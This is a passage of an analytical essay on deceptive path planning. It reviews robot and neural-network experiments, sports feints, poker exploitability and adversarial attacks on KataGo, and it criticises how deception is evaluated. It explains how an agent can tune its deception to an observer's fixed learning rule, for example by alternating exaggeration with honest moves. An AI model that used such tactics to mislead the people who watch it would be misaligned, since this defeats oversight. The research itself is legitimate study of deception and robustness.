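Deception that still works against an informed observer gains less against a trusting one than deception designed for trusting observers. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how long observers stay trusting. An observer who meets the same agent repeatedly, and finds out afterwards where it was going, can correct their guesses without working out how the agent plans its deception.

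On the grid, the observer could count how many of the agents whose first three steps were to the left ended up at L and how many at R. If nine in ten went to R, it assigns R a probability of 0.9 the next time it sees this opening. The strategic observer reached the same figure by knowing that nine agents in ten exaggerate and that honest agents always go sideways first. Counting works without a theory of deception, as long as the observer learns the outcomes and agents keep their habits long enough for past counts to predict what later agents will do.

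### Six rounds with the same robot

Dragan and colleagues tested this kind of learning in their Study 7. They recruited 60 people online and kept the 51 who answered a control question correctly. Each participant watched videos of a disc moving in six different layouts. Each video paused halfway so the participant could guess the goal and rate their confidence, and the rest of the video then revealed the answer.

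One group saw only exaggerated paths and another only ambiguous ones. For the third group, the disc took an exaggerated path in the first round and then followed the mixed strategy from the previous section. Dragan and colleagues left out switching paths because their effect depends too much on when the video pauses.

In the first round, exaggeration fooled every participant who saw it, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40 percent. By the sixth round, exaggeration was much less effective, and the ambiguous path fooled significantly more people (F(1,39) = 7.74, p < 0.01). Over all six rounds, about half the guesses about ambiguous paths were wrong, roughly what random guessing between two goals would produce.

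Over the whole series, strategy had a significant effect on the number of wrong guesses (F(2,295) = 11.92, p < 0.0001), and the mixed strategy caused more of them than either exaggeration (p < 0.0001) or ambiguity (p < 0.001). Exaggeration and ambiguity did not differ significantly, which Dragan and colleagues attribute to the small numbers of people and rounds. But the six-round total also combines early rounds, in which exaggeration did better, with later ones, in which it did worse, so the two strategies' totals could be similar even though people were learning.

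Participants who faced the mixed strategy mostly kept believing the disc. They tended to guess wrong in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6, when it exaggerated, and right in rounds 3 and 5, when it moved honestly. Someone who believed every movement would have been wrong in four rounds out of six, while an observer in equilibrium is wrong only half the time. The mixed strategy therefore led because people had not yet stopped trusting the disc and because the random sequence happened to include more deceptive rounds than honest ones. Dragan and colleagues expect this lead to vanish over a much longer series, leaving mixing and ambiguity equally effective.

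The overall test may make differences look more certain than they are. The participants gave 306 answers in all, and the test's 295 degrees of freedom suggest that it treated most of these answers as independent, although answers from the same person are related. Each layout also seems to have appeared in only one round, so some of the change between rounds may be due to the layouts. The comparison in the last round avoids this second problem if both groups saw the same layout.

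### How long trust lasts

The grid gives a rough idea of when exaggeration stops working. Suppose the observer starts as if it had seen three honest movements and no deceptive ones. It adds each new outcome to its tally and takes the next movement at face value unless deceptive movements outnumber honest ones. An agent that always exaggerates fools this observer only four times.

With the payoffs from the previous section, each successful exaggeration earns the agent 14 and each failed one loses it 6. Choosing between plain and exaggerated paths with equal probability earns an average of 7 per encounter, whatever the observer does. After six encounters, the agent that always exaggerates has earned 44, slightly more than the 42 expected from mixing. After seven, its total has dropped to 38, compared with an expected 49 from mixing. If the observer started with more trust, always exaggerating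 would take longer to fall behind.

An agent that knows how the observer keeps its tally can do better than either. It exaggerates four times, then walks plainly to its goal while the observer distrusts it. This evens the tally, so the observer trusts it again, and the agent goes back to exaggerating. By alternating, the agent fools the observer every time and earns an average of 17 per encounter from then on.

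The observer updates its tally with experience by a rule as fixed as the naive formula, so an agent can tune its behaviour to that rule too. To protect itself, the observer would have to notice the alternation or make some guesses at random.

### Four hundred rounds with a neural network

Cao and colleagues had two computer programs play a much longer series. They presented a three-page version of the work at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, in May 2026, and describe the experiments more fully in a longer version.

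Cao and colleagues' observer is an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. It receives the agent's coordinates and outputs a probability for each of five goals. They first trained it on shortest paths, cut off at random points, so its training included no deceptive paths before the first encounter. In each encounter, it predicts the goal from the first 40 to 60 percent of the path. It then receives the whole path and the real goal, and updates its weights once.

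The agents moved on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 cells with large obstacles. Cao and colleagues compared five of them, running 400 encounters with each and repeating the experiment 100 times with different random seeds:

- an honest agent that heads directly for its goal
- the ambiguity model of Liu and colleagues
- DEAM, another planner that learns to make its goal ambiguous
- a reactive planner, which adjusts after every encounter and earns less when the observer assigned its real goal a high probability
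- DeMP, their own planner, which makes similar adjustments but also revises the starting point for them after every second encounter

The extra revision in DeMP is meant to find a way of moving that still deceives the observer after the observer has learned from it.

Liu's ambiguity model deceived the observer well at first, because the observer had mostly seen shortest paths. But the agent kept taking much the same path, and the observer gradually learned where it led. The other three comparison agents also became easier to predict. DeMP kept the observer's belief in the real goal lowest throughout the 400 encounters, but took slightly longer paths. Cao and colleagues present these results as curves without a table of values, so the size of DeMP's advantage is hard to state exactly.

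The ambiguous path stayed effective in Study 7 but not here, probably because of what the observers could learn. Dragan's participants saw a new layout each time, and the first half of an ambiguous path gave them little reason to prefer either goal. Liu's model doesn't ensure that agents with different goals share a path, so an observer who keeps seeing the same map may learn which path goes with which goal.

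The timing of DeMP's extra revision also affected how well it worked. When Cao and colleagues applied the revision after every encounter, DeMP did about as badly as the reactive planner. Waiting for several encounters worked better, but waiting too long made the agent slow to respond to what the observer had learned.

The next test added a pirate that tried to intercept the agent. The test used agents and observers as they were after 50, 200 and 400 encounters, with no further learning. In each of 100 trials per setting, the pirate started from a random position and took the shortest path toward whichever goal the observer considered most likely. With every method, the pirate captured the agent more often when the observer had more experience. The capture rate rose most slowly for DeMP, so DeMP slowed the observer's progress without stopping it.

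### Why a reactive planner falls behind

Cao and colleagues attribute the reactive planner's decline to adaptation lag. The planner adjusts to the observer it has just met, but the observer has learned something new by the next encounter. The researchers argue that this disadvantage accumulates.

But the observer lags too, because it learns from the planner's last path and the planner has since changed. The table shows what happens on the grid if each side always does what would have worked best in the previous round.

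| Round | Agent | Observer | Observer's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exaggerates | Trusts | Wrong |
| 2 | Exaggerates | Distrusts | Right |
| 3 | Walks plainly | Distrusts | Wrong |
| 4 | Walks plainly | Trusts | Right |

Round 5 is the same as round 1, and the observer is right exactly half the time. Neither side therefore gains an advantage when both lag equally. To do better, the observer must learn faster than the planner or learn something the planner can't change.

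### What the observer may have memorised

The destination could be the same in every episode, meaning every encounter. Cao and colleagues write in their appendix that they pick the real goal at random at the beginning of each episode, but in the same paragraph they write that they pick one of five combinations of start and goal at the beginning of the experiment. If that combination stays the same throughout a run, the observer receives the same answer 400 times.

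Two details suggest a fixed goal. The agent's only input is its own position, so it could not use a single learned policy to pursue different goals at different times. Cao and colleagues also describe DeMP as adapting within a single planning task. Neither detail is conclusive, since the agent might have learned a separate policy for each goal.

If the goal is fixed, the observer doesn't need to understand deceptive movement. A thief who has seen a cash van stop at the same bank 50 days in a row can wait there without studying its route. The observer would be learning the prior, P(G), but the interesting question is whether it can learn the likelihood, P(path | G). No path could hide the goal from an observer who relied on the prior alone, so DeMP would have succeeded because the network failed to apply what it had memorised when the path looked unfamiliar.

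If the goal changes from one encounter to the next, the decline of Liu's model is much stronger evidence, because the observer must have learned to connect deceptive paths with their destinations. To distinguish the two cases, the researchers could show the observer honest paths to all five goals after 400 encounters. If it kept naming the same goal, it would have memorised the destination. Cao and colleagues do not report such a test.

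The planner also gets unusually good feedback, because after each encounter it learns the probability that the observer assigned to every goal. A convoy that avoids an ambush may find out where the enemy was waiting, but not that the enemy considered the real destination 30 percent likely. The observer's feedback is more realistic, because anyone who watches the agent arrive knows where it went. With less information about the observer's beliefs, DeMP might fall behind sooner.

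It is also unclear how far DeMP anticipates the observer. Cao and colleagues derive a term that describes how the agent's path will change the observer's later predictions. Calculating it requires knowing the observer's weights and learning rule, but the planner receives only predictions. In the experiments, they used an approximation that takes less computation and leaves out second-order terms. DeMP's paths became more varied over time, and variety alone can make an agent's behavior harder to learn. A planner that varied its paths at random, without the extra revision, would have been a useful comparison.

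It is also unclear how the two adaptive planners started. According to one passage, DeMP and the reactive planner both began by imitating about 10,000 paths from Liu's ambiguity model. According to another, both began honestly, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that DeMP was the most deceptive from the beginning. Comparing the two planners is fair either way because they started the same, but DeMP's early lead over the other agents would mean less if it had already learned to deceive.

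This observer makes one adjustment per encounter, using only the latest path. An observer that kept all the earlier paths and trained on them repeatedly might catch up with DeMP well before 400 encounters.

### Feints in sport

Athletes see many deceptive movements and usually learn the outcome within a second. In 2006, Robin Jackson and colleagues showed videos of an approaching runner to 14 skilled rugby players and 14 novices. The videos stopped early, and the viewers predicted which way the runner would go. A deceptive side-step made the novices less accurate, but the skilled players were equally accurate with and without it.

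Later studies found that experts can be fooled too. Raffan, Mann and Savelsbergh (2024), in *Expertise and Deceptive Movements in Sport*, describe a replication in which the side-step also misled skilled players, though less than novices. Güldenpenning, Kunde and Weigelt (2017), in *How to Trick Your Opponent*, reviewed 24 studies from several sports. Of the 21 that compared deceptive with honest movements, 17 found that the deceptive ones were harder to predict. Experts usually did better than novices, but deception still made their predictions worse. *Deceptive Body Movements Reverse Spatial Cueing in Soccer* reports that step-overs often led even highly skilled players to predict the wrong direction.

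Experience can also make people easier to fool. In a boxing experiment in *Influence of sport expertise in facilitating and inhibiting the recognition*, experts reacted to 47 percent of feints, intermediate boxers to 30 percent, and beginners to 23 percent. Perhaps boxers who have learned to react quickly to real punches also react to more false ones.

Comparing experts with novices doesn't show that the experts improved by being fooled. They may have started with more talent, and they have also learned many other things about movement. Brault, Bideau and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Deception in Movement*, put rugby players in a virtual game and found that experts relied on the runner's centre of mass, while novices followed the turn of the upper body and the placement of the foot. A runner can twist their shoulders one way and go the other, but their centre of mass has to follow their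 actual path. The disc in Dragan's videos gives observers no second cue like this.

Experts may also know when to commit. In a second experiment, Brault and colleagues let participants move to intercept the virtual runner. Güldenpenning and colleagues report that the experts waited significantly longer than the novices before moving. On the grid, no path can fool an observer who waits until the agent is fewer than three steps from R. Waiting helps only if the observer still has enough time to act.

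Athletes can also learn how often to expect deception. Handball goalkeepers were more inclined than field players to judge a throw as fake, even though both groups were equally good at telling fakes from real throws. Fakes are common in handball penalties, and missing one can lead to a goal, so this suspicion may serve goalkeepers well. Jackson, Barton and colleagues (2018), in *Stepovers and Signal Detection*, also measured suspicion separately from the ability to tell fakes from real movements. In their soccer experiment, highly skilled players were better at telling the two apart than less skilled ones.

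Head fakes in basketball offer more direct evidence of learning from recent outcomes. A player looks to one side while passing to the other, which usually slows the opponent's response. In one experiment reviewed by Güldenpenning and colleagues, 24 novices responded more slowly to head fakes when fakes made up 25 or 50 percent of passes, but not when they made up 75 percent. In another, a head fake did not slow basketball experts who had just seen one. Soccer players and non-athletes did not adjust in this way.

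Güldenpenning, Böer and colleagues (2024), in *Context-specific adaptation for head fakes in basketball*, tested whether people adjust to individual opponents. They showed 34 students photographs of three players who faked 20, 50 or 80 percent of their passes, and told the students these rates in advance. The players appeared in random order over 360 trials. With the player who faked least, students took 332 milliseconds to respond to a genuine pass and 349 to a fake. This difference depended significantly on how often the player faked, so the students adjusted to each player.

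However, much of the adjustment could come from memory of a single event. When the students saw a head turned to the right, they tended to recall their response the last time they had seen a head turned that way. If a player often fakes, the last such pass was probably also a fake, so the same response is usually correct again. An observer can therefore adapt to a frequent deceiver without estimating how often the player deceives or asking why.

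This kind of memory has the same weakness as the tally. Güldenpenning and colleagues conclude that, in theory, a player would do the most harm by repeating the head movement and changing the direction of the pass. They leave open whether anyone could plan this during a game. The students they tested pressed keys in response to photographs, which is very different from defending against a moving opponent.

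Attempts to teach people to recognise feints have had mixed results. In one study, handball goalkeepers practised for 20 minutes a day on seven days, partly with videos in which an arrow showed the direction of the throw. They became better at predicting throws, while goalkeepers who watched unedited match footage did not. Fakes remained harder to predict than genuine throws after training. In a beach-volleyball study, novices did not improve after two 25-minute video sessions.

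Raffan and colleagues know of no study that trained people against movements that conceal the true direction, which are the counterpart of the ambiguous path. Such training has dealt only with movements that suggest a false direction. Experience may help less against concealment. In a tennis experiment they describe, skilled players predicted ordinary strokes better than less skilled players did, but lost much of this advantage when the opponent hid the direction until late in the stroke.

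## What a score against one fixed observer shows

Studies of deceptive planning usually report how well a path misleads an observer model that the researchers chose in advance, often the same model that the planner used. A high score shows that the agent is an effective deceiver only if the real observer interprets movement as the model does, doesn't learn from earlier encounters, doesn't know how the agent plans, and acts on the belief that the score measures. If any of these conditions fails, the score can be accurate for the model but not apply to the situation the agent will face.

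### Four conditions on the observer

The best-supported condition is that the model resembles real observers. Savas and colleagues tested their paths on people, with 20 participants for each combination of path and stopping point, and the exaggerated paths misled many participants. However, the statistics for their first study appear to contain an error. That study had four kinds of path and 320 people, but the reported degrees of freedom, F(2, 228), fit the design of their second study, which had three kinds of path and 240 people.

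On the grid, a naive observer favours L after three steps left for every positive β, so the model can predict the observer's guess correctly even with the wrong estimate of how much efficiency the observer expects. The model fails if the observer uses a different kind of evidence, such as the knowledge that agents bound for R often start by going left.

Observers can acquire that knowledge through experience. Savas and colleagues let experience change only the prior, which they suggest building from past data when the two sides meet repeatedly. Such an observer would learn how often the agent goes to R, but not how it moves on the way there. Cao and colleagues' neural network updated its whole recognition model, and planners with fixed habits gradually stopped misleading it, although it may just have memorised the destination.

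An observer that knows the method can rerun the planner for each goal instead of learning from experience. A score against the naive formula doesn't account for this, because the formula doesn't take information about the planner as input.

The remaining condition concerns what the observer does with its belief. Rostobaya and colleagues object that earlier work usually defined the deceiver's objective in terms of the observer's beliefs, without considering how those beliefs affect the observer's actions. This left unclear how much deception a given mission needs.

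The grid shows the difference even when the observer is naive. Suppose the observer guesses the goal after three steps. The exaggerated path lowers its belief in R to 0.0025 by then, but any belief below one half produces the same wrong guess, so one step to the left is enough. An agent that goes left 1, up 6 and right 4 reaches R in 11 steps instead of 15, and the observer's belief in R after three steps is 0.12. Over the whole journey, the belief in R averages 0.38 on this path and 0.31 on the exaggerated one. The longer path deceives better by that measure, even though both paths produce the same wrong guess.

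Suttle and colleagues built this idea into a planner. Their observer can obstruct the agent once, by placing an obstacle at one of several points. If b(G) is its belief in goal G, and J(G, i) is the cost of reaching G after obstacle i, then

observer's choice: the obstacle i that maximises Σ b(G) · J(G, i)

agent's cost: J(real goal, chosen obstacle)

Even very different beliefs have the same cost for the agent if they lead to the same obstacle. One version of the planner minimises this cost, and another minimises the largest expected cost that the observer believes it can impose.

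Suttle and colleagues compared these planners with the belief-based planners from Savas and colleagues on two grid maps. On one map, the belief-based exaggeration planner returned the shortest path at every setting, so it didn't deceive. On the other, it took detours to influence beliefs about goals that the observer couldn't obstruct.

The planners that accounted for the observer's action tended to do better when the obstacle appeared while both the belief and the route were still easy to affect. This period lasted from step 1 to step 5 on the first map and from step 19 to step 30 on the second, although belief-based ambiguity did best on the second map after step 26. Outside these periods, the belief-based planners did better on the first map and the results were mixed on the second. Two maps are too few to show how common either pattern is. The observer also used the naive formula throughout,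 so the comparison tests only the link between belief and action.

### The same agents against two observers

As in the earlier sections, a wrong guess adds 20 to the agent's payoff and each extra step subtracts 1. The observer guesses after three steps. The best-responding observer knows how agents bound for each goal choose their paths and makes the guess that is most often right.

| Agent | Naive observer | Best-responding observer |
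|---|---|---|
| Always exaggerates | 14 | −6 |
| Takes the ambiguous path | 10 | 10 |
| Exaggerates half the time | 7 | 7 |
| Always moves plainly | 0 | 0 |

Always exaggerating is the best of the four methods against the naive observer and the worst against the best-responding one. The other three methods have the same payoffs against both observers.

The ambiguous path scores 10 against an informed observer only if agents heading for L start the same way. A fair test must therefore specify how agents move for each possible goal, including agents that have nothing to hide.

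The difference between the two columns is the part of the payoff that depends on the observer's ignorance. For exaggeration, this difference is 20, which is more than the agent's entire profit against the naive observer.

A low score against the naive observer is no more conclusive than a high one. Plain movement scores 0 in both columns, but it would score 20 against an observer who always infers the opposite goal. A researcher who tested only the naive observer would conclude that plain movement can't mislead anyone.

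Rankings from one kind of observer can also shape later research. Savas and colleagues tested only exaggerated paths on people because Dragan and colleagues had already found that these deceived unsuspecting viewers more than ambiguous paths did. Against the equilibrium defender in Rostobaya and colleagues' study, however, ambiguous paths ranked higher. Researchers who choose which paths to test by their effect on unsuspecting viewers can therefore exclude the ones most likely to work on a suspicious observer.

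### What fixed observers are good for

A fixed observer makes testing fast because researchers can calculate its beliefs for a whole map in advance. Recruiting people or training a new observer for every planner would take much longer.

A fixed observer also makes results comparable, because two research groups using the same map and formula should get the same score. Tournaments between programs lack this advantage. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, point out that a tournament shows only how programs do against one another, and that the outcome can depend on details such as a cap on winnings.

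A naive observer may be realistic for a single encounter. People who see a convoy only once have little chance to learn its habits. If they also have no reason to expect a trick, the payoff of 14 is a better forecast than −6. Planning for the worst case would lead the convoy to give up a deception that would probably have worked.

Keeping the observer fixed also helps explain a planner's behavior. Savas and colleagues planned routes through Manhattan using real traffic speeds. When the agent had to arrive within 30 minutes with a probability of at least 0.8, it took a shortest route. With 40 minutes, it headed for the decoy first. The observer model was the same both times, so the extra ten minutes explain the change. If the observer had been learning between runs, the new route might have been a response to that instead.

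If a planner fails to mislead even the fixed observer it optimises against, either the software has an error or the map leaves too little room for deception. Researchers should find out which before testing stronger observers.

### Trying to deceive and succeeding

An exaggerating agent that earns −6 has still behaved deceptively, even though it failed to deceive the observer. Rostobaya and colleagues define deception as concealing private information, or conveying false information, to gain an advantage, so an act can be deceptive even if no one believes it. The agent chose the same path, for the same reason, as one that earns 14.

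An observer's wrong guess doesn't prove deception either, because an honest agent and a double-bluffing one take the same path and can cause the same wrong guess.

Researchers could tell honest, exaggerating and double-bluffing agents apart by changing what the agent expects of its observer. An honest agent would walk straight to R whatever it expected. An exaggerating agent would shorten its journey from 15 steps to nine if it believed nobody was watching. A double-bluffer would also take nine steps if it believed this, but would switch to exaggeration if it expected a naive observer. Many planners take the observer model as an input, so researchers would only need to replace that model to run the experiment. The experiment is harder with an agent that has learned its behaviour and has no separate observer model to replace.

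An evaluation should therefore report how often the agent tries to deceive separately from how often it succeeds. A falling success rate could mean that the agent has become more honest, or only that the observer has improved. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the ambiguity model kept trying to deceive, and only its success declined. Its deception might work again in a place where nobody had seen it before.

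### A stronger test

Researchers could start by testing every deceptive agent against every available observer. The observers should include the naive formula, one that always infers the opposite goal, one that plays an equilibrium strategy, and both warned and unwarned people. The results form a table with a row for each agent and a column for each observer, and all entries should use the same measure.

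Averaging each row would bring back part of the original problem, because the average depends on which observers are in the pool. Suppose some observers trust every movement and the rest always infer the opposite goal. The payoffs above then give the agents these averages.

| Agent | 90% trusting | 60% trusting | 30% trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always exaggerates | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Takes the ambiguous path | 10 | 10 | 10 |
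| Exaggerates half the time | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Always moves plainly | 2 | 8 | 14 |

Exaggeration has the highest average score when more than 80 percent of the observers in the pool are trusting, and plain movement has the highest when fewer than half are. The average is informative if the pool resembles the observers the agent will meet, but a pool chosen because the programs were already available may not resemble them.

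The table should also include a new observer for each agent, trained on that agent's own paths. Researchers would stop the agent from adapting, generate paths to every goal, and show the observer where each one ended. They would train the observer until its guesses about new paths stopped improving, then record the agent's score against it.

The observer's training set should include honest agents in a realistic proportion. An observer trained only on exaggerating agents would learn to infer the opposite goal every time and would be wrong about every honest agent. If nobody would use such an observer, a deceptive agent's failure to fool it means little.

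For each agent, the main result would be the lowest payoff in its row. The number of journeys the trained observer needed is also worth reporting, because deception that fails after five journeys may still suit an agent that will travel only once, but not one that makes the same trip every week.

An observer that plays an equilibrium strategy doesn't replace this training, because it protects itself against every possible attacker instead of exploiting the one it faces. In the defence game on the grid, it puts only about half as much defence at an exaggerating attacker's real target as an informed defender does. A test that stopped at the equilibrium defender would therefore underestimate how badly exaggeration can fail.

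Existing studies cover only part of such a table.

| Agent | Naive formula | Equilibrium defender | Observer that learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated path | Masters and Sardina, by way of the decoy | Rostobaya and colleagues | Dragan and colleagues, with people |
| Ambiguous path | Liu and colleagues | Rostobaya and colleagues | Dragan and colleagues, with people; Cao and colleagues, with a network |
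| Equilibrium strategy | Rostobaya and colleagues | Rostobaya and colleagues | None of these studies |
| DeMP | None of these studies | None of these studies | Cao and colleagues |

The entries in a row aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different maps and measures. Rostobaya and colleagues came closest to a common scale, because they measured everything by the defence at the real target. However, they tested the exaggerated and ambiguous paths only against the equilibrium defender, and the naive defender only against the equilibrium attacker. They therefore give no result for those paths against the naive defender they were designed to mislead. Without it, their experiments can't show how much tuning helps, or how much of that advantage disappears when the defender becomes strategic.

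No row in the table includes an observer trained until it stopped improving. Cao and colleagues came close with their three agents with fixed habits, but they don't report whether further training would have improved the network. DeMP kept changing while the network learned, so no observer trained on a finished version of it. Cao and colleagues also used only one type of observer.

### Exploitability in poker

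In game theory, a strategy's exploitability is how far its payoff against a best-responding opponent falls below the payoff that a perfect strategy could guarantee. On the grid, that guaranteed payoff is 10, because the ambiguous path earns 10 whatever the observer does, and an observer can hold any agent to 10 or less by tossing a coin. The ambiguous path therefore has an exploitability of 0, compared with 3 for exaggerating half the time, 10 for plain movement and 16 for constant exaggeration.

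Lisý and Bowling measured this quantity for programs that play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any number of their chips. Each player holds two private cards, and each bet may reveal something about them. The cards correspond to the agent's real goal, and the bets correspond to its steps.

The tester, Local Best Response, works like a strategic observer. It starts with the 1,326 possible private hands, removes those its own cards rule out, and gives the rest equal weight. After every action by the opposing program, it multiplies each hand's weight by the probability that the program would act that way with that hand, which it gets by querying the program's strategy. It then makes the most profitable bet, assuming that nobody will raise afterwards.

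In matches among the top three programs at the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the winner gained less than 0.024 big blinds per hand, where a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs and two earlier ones from the University of Alberta against Local Best Response. Each lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, while a program that folded every hand would lose 0.75.

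The ranking also changed. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, but Act1 was the least exploitable of the four. This didn't show in the matches because none of the competing programs was built to exploit a particular opponent. Lisý and Bowling could not test the winner, but expected it to be highly exploitable.

The result also depends on the tester. Against one of the Alberta programs, Local Best Response won 619 thousandths of a big blind per hand when it could bet from the first round, but 5,062 when it had to wait until the last two rounds. Local Best Response tends to bet before the opponent has revealed enough.

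In another test, the program used complete information about the cards but considered only a few bet sizes. Limited to the same sizes, the tester lost 536 thousandths per hand, although a true best response would have won 90. A researcher who stopped there would have thought the program safe, but the tester won 2,403 when it could choose from 56 bet sizes.

Training an opponent against a strategy gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the strategy is. If a neural network can't learn to predict an agent's goal from its paths, the paths may contain no information about the goal, or the network may be the wrong kind of observer. Trying several kinds of observer makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

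### Trained opponents in Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could query KataGo's neural network to predict replies. With less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, it learned to win more than 97 percent of games against a version that searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

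The adversary loses to amateur players. It beats KataGo by luring it into leaving a large ring of its own stones unprotected. KataGo's wins against professionals had not ruled out such weaknesses, because professionals try to play well instead of searching for one program's mistakes. In the same way, an observer who always infers the opposite goal defeats every exaggerating agent on the grid but misjudges every honest one.

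KataGo's developer began adding examples of the ring attack to the program's training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, report that the resulting program never lost to the original adversary. When they trained the adversary further against the improved program, the adversary's win rate rose to 92 percent.

The attacks work less well when KataGo examines more positions before each move. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research by the institute FAR.AI, one adversary beat the December 2023 version in 65 percent of games when KataGo made 4,096 search visits per move, and in 27 percent when it made 65,536. However, at the higher setting, another adversary won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, the newest that Tseng and colleagues tested.

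They also ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to find a new weakness. Afterwards they played every adversary against every version of KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, each version usually beat all the earlier adversaries. Studies of deceptive planning lack a table of results from this kind of pairing.

Yet a newly trained adversary that had never played the intermediate versions beat the final one in 81 percent of games at 512 visits. Training it took less than 5 percent of the computing power used for the defence. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 percent, so the nine rounds had given KataGo some protection. But results against existing opponents alone would have made the final version look much safer than it was.

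Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took fewer resources than finding one. Misleading a fixed observer is easy for a similar reason, because the planner prepares for only one opponent, which never responds. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a wider variety of attacks or using methods that look for an equilibrium more directly, and note that one such method had beaten professional poker players by 2018.

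*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that finds weaknesses without training a new opponent. It searches for situations in which an existing program performs badly. A similar search could test a deceptive planner by varying the map, the start and the goals to find cases where its path gives the real goal away early.

An opponent should also be much easier to train for path planning than for Go, because an observer on the grid only has to choose between two goals rather than play a whole game. If the planner always returns the same path for each goal, an observer that has seen one completed journey to each goal can predict every later one.
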